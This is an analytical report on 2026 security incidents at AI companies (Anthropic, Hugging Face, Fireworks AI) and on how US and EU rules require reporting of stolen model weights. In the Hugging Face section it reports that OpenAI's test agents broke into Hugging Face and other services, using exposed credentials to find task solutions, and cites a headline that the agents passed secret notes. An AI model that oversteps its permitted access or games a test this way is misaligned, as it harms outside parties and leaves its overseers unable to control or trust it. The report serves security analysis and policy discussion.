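On 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could access unpublished files from its website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) traces the exposure to Anthropic's content management system, the program it used to prepare and publish web pages. The system made every uploaded blog post, image and document public unless somebody marked it private, and it served files to people who had not logged in. Anyone who knew how to request a draft could therefore get it, even if it appeared nowhere on the website.

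Two security researchers, Roy Paz of the firm LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 files that had not appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Many were banners, logos and other leftovers from old blog posts, but the sensitive ones included a draft announcement of a new model, a PDF about an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

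"Exposure" describes this incident better than "leak" or "breach" because Anthropic left the files open to the public by mistake, and nobody passed them on or broke in. The company would also have had difficulty claiming the drafts as trade secrets, because it had not restricted access to them.

In the draft announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Claude Mythos, its most powerful model to date. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic considered the model far ahead of all others at finding and exploiting security flaws, and expected similar models to follow that would outpace the people defending computer systems. It planned to give defenders early access so that they could strengthen their code first. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release.

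The draft also used the name Capybara, for a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that two versions of what appeared to be the draft had surfaced online by 27 March, differing only in the name. Someone had replaced "Mythos" with "Capybara" throughout the second version but missed the subtitle. Anthropic was probably still choosing between the names.

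Anthropic closed the file store on the day Fortune contacted it. A spokesperson blamed human error in configuring the system and said that Anthropic's own AI tools had nothing to do with it. The spokesperson said the files were early drafts and did not involve customer data, AI systems or the company's security architecture. Anthropic also confirmed that it was testing the new model with a small group of customers and called the model a "step change".

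The disclosure was forced and took hours. Fortune published both articles late that evening. The delay is a poor guide to how long the files had been open, which Anthropic has not disclosed, or to how many people had found them. If the drafts that surfaced the next day were genuine, someone besides Fortune and its two experts probably had copies, because the store was already closed by then.

Fortune's private warning let Anthropic close public access to the files before thousands of readers learned about them. If Paz and Pauwels had kept quiet, the files would have stayed open to anyone else who looked. The articles were also useful to other companies, which could check whether their own content systems made uploads public by default. Nolan points out that Apple, Google and others have made similar mistakes, and that AI coding tools make such files much easier to find.

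The drafts were of little use to an attacker. The parts that journalists have described covered what Mythos could do and contained no exploitable flaw. There is no public sign that an attacker used the drafts. Defenders learned a few days early that such a model was coming, but they couldn't use the drafts to patch anything.

### Strangers with access to the model

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but withheld it from the general public. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using it. According to The Next Web, the group's members talk in a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration.

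The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the Bloomberg report. It had therefore had access for about two weeks when the story came out. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview" through an outside vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The wording suggests that Anthropic first heard of the group from Bloomberg, but the company may have already known something and chosen neutral language, as companies tend to do at the start of an investigation.

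If the contractor's employee was allowed to use Mythos and let the rest of the Discord group in, this was a leak of access. For the other members it was a breach, since they had no right to use the model. Mistral's model got out in a similar way, through a customer's employee, but that employee had a file of the model to post. The Discord group had only a connection to Anthropic's model, which Anthropic could cut off. Whoever found the xAI key had similar access.

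That difference is less reassuring for Mythos than for earlier models. Someone needs the weights to run a model cheaply or remove its safety training, but can find a flaw in a bank's software with only the model's answers, and closing the account doesn't take those back. No attack that used the group's access has become public. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what a user might do with it, so two weeks of access for outsiders was a serious failure of that policy even if this group did nothing harmful.

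Without the report, the group would have had no reason to stop, and Anthropic might not have looked at the vendor's environment for some time. After the report, other companies with early access to Mythos could also check which of their contractors could reach it. The public statement would have been little help to anyone trying to copy the group, because Anthropic named neither the vendor nor the weakness. The group could have learned what to look for from the drafts that Anthropic exposed in March, but no public evidence connects the two incidents.

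### The Cathedral break-in

In October a start-up called Cathedral broke into Anthropic's internal network under the company's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral that year. The Washington Post first reported the break-in. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that Cathedral needed less than 12 hours and reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts, staff salaries and job offers.

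Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that the company said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or users' messages to Claude, and that the weakness was in another supplier's business software. Anthropic shut off the access on the same day and stopped using the software. Its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, which is better than Google did with Ding, but had apparently missed the rest.

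Security researchers cited by TRT Haber blamed poor basic security around outside software. They saw nothing as sophisticated as the attack in Sabah's headline, which described one AI hacking another. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved something another company supplied: a content system in March, a vendor's environment in April and business software in October. Strong protection for the weights does not protect these systems, which many more people need to use.

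They can still hold valuable information, such as research ideas in messages and transcripts like those Cathedral reached. Anthropic's description of the systems suggests that the messages and transcripts mostly concerned sales and administration. Outsiders can't check this, just as they couldn't check OpenAI's claim that the 2023 intruder had read only company-wide Slack channels. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept its breach from the public for more than a year.

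Cathedral's report to Anthropic did the most immediate good, because it let the company fix the flaw before somebody with worse intentions found it. A senior official in the Trump administration concluded that if a few young founders could get in, China might soon do the same. The press coverage helped other companies less. Neither TRT Haber nor Sabah names the software, so another customer of the same supplier couldn't tell from their articles that it had a problem. The omission also kept the details from attackers, and there is no report of anyone repeating the break-in elsewhere.

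### What Anthropic told investors about weight theft

News of the Cathedral break-in came hours after Anthropic filed the documents for its share offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Anthropic wrote in the risk section that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* carries the news agency report, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) credits to Reuters. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* places the passage on page 52 of the prospectus.

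Anthropic did not report any theft of its weights. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the filing's discussion of possible thefts. For example, states might try to break in, applicants might get jobs under false identities, and outsiders might pressure employees to share information. The lack of a reported theft is decent evidence that Anthropic knew of none, because a company that hides a major loss while selling shares invites lawsuits. It doesn't rule out a theft that Anthropic never noticed.

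Anthropic seems to have delayed a pretraining run before it began, although NDTV's headline suggests that it had just stopped one. The reports use "paused" and "delayed" interchangeably, but their accounts of the filing fit "delayed" better, and the difference affects what was at risk. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. There are no weights to steal until it begins, and then the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, which become more valuable as training goes on. A company that doubts its defences is therefore better off fixing them before pretraining starts.

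Waiting a month is expensive. Diario Popular gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) links to a report that puts it at $33.2 billion for the first nine months. The third quarter alone therefore brought in

$$\frac{33.2 - 16.3}{3} \approx \$5.6 \text{ billion per month}$$

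If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a figure chosen for illustration, each month of delay would cost about $560 million, though some of those sales would still come later. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company would be unlikely to accept those risks unless it believed the threat to its weights was real.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to mention the delay. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk, and Anthropic filled about 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages with them. Delaying for security also makes a company that advertises its caution look good. The reports don't say which safeguards Anthropic added or whether anyone outside the company tested them.

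This information was mainly useful to investors, who could allow for the chance that security work would delay future models too, since Anthropic wrote that it might stop training again. The admission doesn't seem to have deterred them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and according to a headline on the same page, they opened 34% higher on 19 November. Many things affect a share price on its first day, so this shows only that a company can be candid about weight theft and still have a successful offering.

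A thief could learn from the passage that Anthropic had once thought its defences inadequate for its next model. But the published accounts do not describe the weakness, and the company had presumably dealt with it by the time of the filing. No attack based on the passage is publicly known.

### Hugging Face's notice about an unknown attacker

Hugging Face, the site that had hosted the leaked Mistral model, found intruders in its own systems in July. It announced the breach on Thursday 16 July, probably no more than three days after detecting it. The company could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know who was behind it or which model powered the agents.

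Hugging Face's notice was unusually detailed for one written so early. The company explained which part of its infrastructure the intruder had entered. It said it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials the intruder had reached and informed law enforcement. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which are codes that let a program log in for its owner, and to review recent activity on their accounts.

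Five days later, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. It had been testing them on a set of hacking tasks, and they had broken into Hugging Face to look for the solutions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | OpenAI has a security incident inside its own systems |
| 9 July | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
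| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it, with the attacker unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds seven points to its statement, alongside a 23-page report by Hugging Face |
| 5 August | Two OpenAI employees describe the incident at a conference |

*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) is the source for the dates of the first two events. Forlini concludes that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI could connect the trouble in its own systems with the break-in only after that disclosure.

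Forlini's reading is very likely right, although OpenAI's statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" seems to contradict it. Both accounts can be true if the team noticed strange behaviour within OpenAI's network, which it had been dealing with since at least 4 July, without realising that some of it had reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's other statements support her reading. The company wrote that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies got in touch. In a technical report published in August, it also dated the finding that its agents had probably carried out the attack to 20 July, four days after the notice. Nobody has published the internal messages that would settle the question.

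Hugging Face's disclosure was clearly voluntary. OpenAI's is harder to classify, because the breach was already public but OpenAI's role was not. Hugging Face and the police were investigating, and OpenAI may have expected them to discover its role. Still, OpenAI disclosed it within about a day of working out what had happened, if the date it gave is correct.

### What the notice made possible

If Hugging Face had kept quiet about the attack, it would not have known who was responsible, and OpenAI would have known that its agents had misbehaved but not what they had done outside. OpenAI might eventually have found the truth in its own logs, or the police might have traced the attack back to it, but either would probably have taken longer. In the meantime, OpenAI could have kept running similar tests without knowing how badly one of them had gone.

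The notice also led to warnings for other online services. OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and found that they had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more in other tests. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly. It hasn't named them in its statement, so the public doesn't know how they responded.

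Security teams unconnected to either company could also use the information. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) relayed the warning to readers in Thailand on 21 July. On 27 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of heads of security had reviewed. The report's account of the attack relied on both companies' disclosures. A company blog post doesn't reach everyone who needs it, though. One reader asked under Hugging Face's notice whether there was a way to receive such announcements automatically.

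Hugging Face's account of its investigation had a less expected benefit for other companies. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The log contained many real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It recommended that other companies have such a model tested and ready before they need it. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models, which suggests that the complaint had some effect.

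This is also a benefit of models whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face makes its money from such models and so has a strong incentive to claim this benefit, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and plausible.

Hugging Face described its weak points only after closing them, and the stolen credentials no longer worked. The details could still have helped someone attack other sites that process uploaded data in a similar way, since those sites might have had the same flaws, but no one has reported such an attack. OpenAI was more careful with flaws its models had found in another company's software. On 21 July it withheld the product's name while the vendor worked on a patch, and it named the product a week later without saying whether the patch was ready.

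OpenAI was slower to publish a full account. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that security researchers and executives were pressing the company to say more. OpenAI had promised a technical report within weeks, but two of its employees described the agents' earlier behaviour at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, before the report appeared. Forlini had to rely on another outlet's report of the talk. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' logs with the sensitive parts removed. Security teams studying the case had much better information from the victim than from the company whose agents had attacked it, at least until OpenAI's report came out in late August.

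### Fireworks AI's two October breaches

Fireworks AI had two breaches in October. The company runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers. A breach at Fireworks can therefore expose many other companies' information.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first breach |
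| Early October | It announces the breach |
| 23 October | Intruders attack a cloud provider that hosts some of its machines |
| 24 October | They reach Fireworks's development machines |
| 2 November | Notion hears of the incident and disconnects from Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have accessed customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks describes the second breach publicly and corrects its account of the first |

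In the first breach, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customers' accounts. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. The group took account and billing information and secrets, the keys and passwords that let one program use another. Fireworks said the theft affected a limited number of accounts and that it had notified all their owners.

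Fireworks has not said who was behind the second breach. The intruders ran their own program on the development machines and gained access to internal data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related material. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg, cites a person familiar with the matter who said there were tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

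Fireworks disclosed the first breach quickly, but its October bulletin was partly wrong and gave customers little reason to worry about their models. On 9 November, 34 days after discovering the breach, Fireworks corrected its early statement about customers' models and datasets, writing that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. It announced the second breach 16 days after the intrusion. Fireworks has not said when it noticed that intrusion, so the disclosure delay may have been shorter.

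### How incomplete is an incomplete model?

The phrase could mean several things. A model is incomplete until training ends, but a copy saved shortly before then may work almost as well as the finished one. A large model is also usually split across several files, and a thief with only some of them can do very little.

A third possibility is more worrying than the phrase suggests. Companies often adapt a public model to their own needs without changing all of its weights. They train a small add-on instead, known as an adapter. Suppose the model contains a square table of $d \times d$ weights. The adapter represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables with $d \times r$ and $r \times d$ numbers, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. Its size relative to the original table is

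$$\frac{2dr}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d}$$

With typical values of $d = 8{,}192$ and $r = 16$, this is about 0.4%, so the adapter for a 140-gigabyte model would take up roughly half a gigabyte. "Incomplete" would be accurate, since the adapter does nothing on its own, but anyone can download the public model it belongs to and combine the two to get the customer's finished product.

Fireworks runs many models with public weights, so some of its customers probably use adapters, but it is unknown whether the intruders got any. By Fireworks's own account of the first breach, they reached parts or unfinished versions of some customers' models. Which of these they reached matters a great deal to the affected customers. Fireworks's public wording is too vague to show whether the intruders stole usable weights, though its letters to those customers may have been more precise.

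### How Notion used the warning

Notion used Fireworks to run models with public weights inside its product and for a feature called Insights, which sorted customers' AI requests into categories to show them how they were using AI. After hearing of the incident on 2 November, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted all its data there. When Fireworks told it four days later that the intruders might have accessed customer data, Notion began another investigation. It switched off Insights, stopped running models through Fireworks and published an advisory for its customers.

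These steps ensured that a third break-in at Fireworks would expose no Notion data, and they gave Notion's customers a chance to consider what they had written in their requests. They could not retrieve files that somebody had copied on 24 October. The customers had no contract with Fireworks and may never have heard of it, so without these two notices they would have had no way of knowing.

Greig's account of Notion's response begins in November, almost four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach. An earlier warning might have led Notion to delete its data in early October, and the second group of intruders would then have found less of it. But Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence anyone had accessed datasets, and leaving a supplier is a lot of trouble for a customer that seems unaffected.

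Speed mattered even more for customers whose keys the intruders had taken. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks that Google's security researchers call "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a company's stolen keys to run AI models at its expense or sell the access to others. Google found cases of fraudulent charges exceeding $100,000 in a day. At that rate, a stolen key that still worked would cost its owner $700,000 a week. The owner can stop the losses in minutes by cancelling the key, but only if it knows the key has been stolen.

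The known facts don't suggest that Fireworks's first announcement showed other criminals where to attack, even though the second breach came only 18 days after the company discovered the first. The first intruders used Fireworks's internal credentials, while the second group came in through a cloud provider it had attacked the day before. Nothing in the reports of the October bulletin would have helped the second group do this.

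## What developers must now report, applied to these cases

In early 2023, when LLaMA leaked and an intruder read OpenAI's staff forum, no general US law required a company to report the loss of model weights or technical secrets. California, New York and the EU have since adopted rules that mention weights. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, has added a rule on serious cyber incidents of any kind. But none of these rules would clearly have required a report in any of the four main cases.

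### What companies had to report in 2023

By 2023 every US state had a law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost in a breach. Definitions varied, but personal data typically meant a name together with something like a Social Security or driver's licence number or bank details. Many states also included login details for an online account. If a breach affected enough residents, the company often had to tell the state's attorney general too.

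A discussion of GPT-4's design contains no data of this kind, so these laws didn't require OpenAI to notify anyone. The forum presumably showed employees' names, but a name alone doesn't usually count. Weights are a slightly less clear case, because models sometimes memorise personal details from their training data. Nobody seems to have treated the LLaMA leak as a personal data breach for that reason.

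The victim of a theft also has no general duty to call the police. Federal law punishes people who know of a serious crime and conceal it, but courts require an active step, such as lying to investigators. Trade secret law allows the owner to sue but doesn't require it. Contracts can require disclosure, and a partner like Microsoft could have negotiated a right to hear about breaches, but no such term is public.

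Since 2018, SEC guidance had called for listed companies such as Meta to disclose cyber incidents that mattered to investors. The guidance set no deadline, and a leak of research weights that Meta was giving away would hardly have qualified. OpenAI was privately held. The SEC adopted its stricter rule in July 2023, and large companies had to start reporting incidents under it on 18 December. OpenAI's silence was therefore probably lawful, based on what is publicly known.

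### Four rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No, only anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes it happened | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only anonymised yearly summaries from 2028 |
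| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident"; the code lists exfiltration of weights | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 5 days in the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No |
| SEC | A cyber incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The SEC | Yes |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. The SEC's deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, so a company that takes two months to decide can still file on time, although it must not delay the decision unreasonably.

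### Why stolen weights may not count in California and New York

SB 53 requires developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, to report every "critical safety incident". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, lists four kinds. One is an incident in which someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission and a person dies or suffers physical injury as a result. Under this clause, a developer whose weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until it has led to someone's death or injury.

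The amended RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same four kinds of incident in the same words. The other three don't fill the gap, because two of them also require harm and the third concerns a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. Both laws include theft among the possible catastrophic risks, but only theft that a model commits without human supervision, not theft of the model.

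Both states also have an emergency rule. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon until the theft has injured somebody, because only then is it a critical safety incident. A court might read the rule more broadly, and a sensible company would call the police anyway.

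Lawmakers in both states narrowed these definitions. In California, an amendment to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. In New York, an early bill published by the New York State Senate covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". It required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but not actual harm. The National Law Review gives the same list for the statute the governor signed in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment that aligned key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

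Under New York's final, narrower wording, the state learns of a theft only after an injury, and only if the developer can connect the injury to the stolen copy, which could be as hard as tracing a phishing email to LLaMA. The earlier wording would have given the state a warning while there was still time to act. One reasonable argument for narrowing it is that "unauthorized access" can be as minor as an engineer opening another team's folder, and an office that receives hundreds of such reports might miss the serious one. But the earlier wording already excluded trivial events by requiring evidence of increased risk.

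The two laws may still discourage companies from hiding a theft, because they regulate what large developers say about their security. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from transfer by insiders and outsiders. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about following that framework. A company whose weights were stolen could stay silent about the theft, but it would take a legal risk if it praised its security.

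The penalties are small for companies of this size. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts before the amendment. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. New York's penalty clause covers only developers above the $500 million threshold, although smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report.

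### The EU's conflicting definitions

The EU comes closest to requiring a report of stolen weights even if no one is injured. Article 55 of its AI Act, which Prighter's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and its security chapter contains the five-day deadline.

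That deadline applies to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The breach does not have to have hurt anyone. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself.

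However, the code also provides that the Act's own definitions prevail over the code's wording, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
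- serious harm to property or the environment.

A company that wanted to stay silent could argue that copying a file does none of these things, since the owner still has the original. It could add that the code's deadline applies when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach. In an ordinary theft, the model is taken but does not cause the break-in. The wording fits a model that escapes or attacks someone much better than one that an intruder copies.

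On the other hand, losing exclusive control of weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce looks like serious harm to property. The drafters also defined exfiltration to include theft by outsiders and gave it its own deadline, which would be strange if such a theft never counted. Companies that sign the code agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

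Official guidance has not settled the question. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in 2025, but Latham & Watkins says in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that it covers high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty. The same firm notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A cautious company would report a theft of weights within five days, but one that didn't would have a reasonable defence.

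The AI Office could learn of a theft by a second route, which has received less attention. Before releasing a model, a company that follows the code gives the office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update this report if something materially undermines the explanation, and the code's examples include "near misses", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If the explanation relied on keeping the weights secure, a theft would surely undermine it. The company would then have to revise the report within a reasonable time and send the new version to the office within five business days of approving it.

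An EU incident report would also contain much more than an American one. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The EU code requires the chain of events and the company's response in the first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a root cause analysis within 60 days after the incident is resolved. In such a final report, OpenAI would have had to explain the still unpublished cause of its forum breach to officials, but not to the public.

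The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### When investors have to be told

The SEC's rule is the only one of the four under which the public would see the company's own report. A listed company files a notice, published on the SEC's website, that describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. The notice can leave out technical details that would interfere with the response. The rule doesn't mention weights or AI, and it doesn't require an injury. It covers unauthorized events on systems the company owns or uses, which can include theft by an employee or a break-in at a supplier.

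An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a company that earns its money by selling access to its models, the theft of its best model's weights would very likely be material. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is such a company. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earn most of their money from advertising and could more easily argue that investors wouldn't consider such a theft important.

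The US Attorney General can postpone a notice that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk, and the Google case shows why this power is useful. Google discovered Ding's main theft on 29 December 2023, eleven days after the rule began to apply. If Alphabet had decided that day that the theft was material, its notice would have been due on 5 January, one day before the FBI searched Ding's home and two days before his flight to Beijing. A public notice could have warned him. Two 30-day postponements would have delayed it until 5 March, the day before his arrest.

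Alphabet does not appear to have filed a notice about Ding, presumably because it didn't think the theft was material. That view is defensible, since Alphabet had more than $300 billion in revenue that year and there was no evidence that anyone else had received the documents. But the company decides for itself whether an incident is material, and it may have an interest in the answer. OpenAI's executives thought the forum breach was minor, so they might well have found it immaterial if the rule had applied to them.

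### The four cases under these rules

The table applies the current rules, including those in force in New York from January 2027, to each event, keeping the company, model and consequences the same. It also includes one row for a hypothetical leak like Meta's or Mistral's, but of a model above all the size thresholds.

| Event | California and New York | EU | SEC | Would the public learn of it from a report? |
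|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) | No |
| Mistral leak | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) | No |
| Similar leak of a model above the thresholds | No, unless it injures somebody (clear) | Possibly, to the AI Office within 5 days (arguable) | Possibly, within 4 business days, if the company is listed (arguable) | Only from an SEC notice |
| OpenAI forum breach | No (clear) | Probably not; otherwise to the AI Office within 5 days (arguable) | No, because the company was private (clear) | No |
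| Google chip secrets | No (clear) | No (clear) | Probably not; otherwise within 4 business days (arguable) | Only from an SEC notice |

LLaMA was far too small for the rules on models. A standard estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (65 \times 10^9) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23}$$

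operations. The EU threshold is about 18 times as high and the American one about 180 times.

The leaked Mistral model started from Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, Mistral would have had to train it on about 22 trillion more tokens, eleven times what Meta had used, to reach even the EU threshold. Mistral almost certainly did not do that. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would have had little reason to choose this one.

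Even for a larger model, it would be less certain that EU rules required a report for a leak than for a breach. Mistral's leaker seems to have been allowed to use the file, so it's debatable whether an "unauthorised actor" took it from secure storage. The strangers who downloaded it were certainly unauthorised, but they got it from Hugging Face rather than from secure storage. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it would only have to meet the Act's vaguer deadline.

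GPT-4 probably exceeded the EU threshold, since outside estimates put its training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. But the intruder reportedly took details from discussions and never reached the weights. The code does not define "associated assets", so a lawyer could argue that they include design details. Arguing that a company-wide chat channel is secure storage would be harder. The two state laws are simpler to apply here, because no weights were lost and nobody was injured.

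No clause in the AI rules requires a company to report the loss of a chip design, even a company like Google that develops models above every threshold. The reporting rules cover models and the harm they do, and Ding took hardware designs and the software that runs on the hardware. Article 55 requires developers to protect the physical infrastructure of their models, so a regulator could still ask whether Google's security was adequate.

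### What confidential reports can and can't do

The argument for confidential reports is that they warn officials without publicity. The company avoids bad press, the thief doesn't learn what investigators know, and competitors don't find out which secrets have leaked. Officials can also compare incidents at several companies and bring in the police. The law firm network act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though it adds that this principle has yet to be proven in practice. A company that doesn't expect punishment is more likely to report early, before it knows everything that happened.

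The main objection is that people outside the company and the government still can't check the reports. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The yearly summaries will combine incidents and omit names, and they must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the RAISE Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports". Under the amended text, the office may share reports with other government bodies, but the public can't request them.

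Confidentiality also limits who gets warned. Both state laws allow officials to share reports within government, but neither requires them to alert other developers who may have the same weakness. Hugging Face's public notice about its July intrusion reached security teams that no regulator would have thought to contact. Officials could pass on a technical warning without naming the victim, as cybersecurity agencies often do, and legislators could easily have written this into the laws.

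Officials also depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them. California and New York let members of the public report incidents too, and California has a separate channel for certain employees, so a regulator may receive a second account. Regulators still need staff to read the reports and ask questions. When the EU code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led work on its security chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and said it needed many more highly qualified staff.

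### Has anyone reported stolen weights?

No report of weight theft under any of these rules appears to be public. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because three of the four rules keep the reports confidential. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no summary in August 2026. Even if the summary gives a count of zero for weights, thefts that injured nobody could still have happened.

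The lack of an SEC notice is somewhat more informative, since these notices are public and easy to search. But only listed companies have to file them, and only for thefts they have noticed and judged important to their investors. Anthropic was not listed until November 2026.
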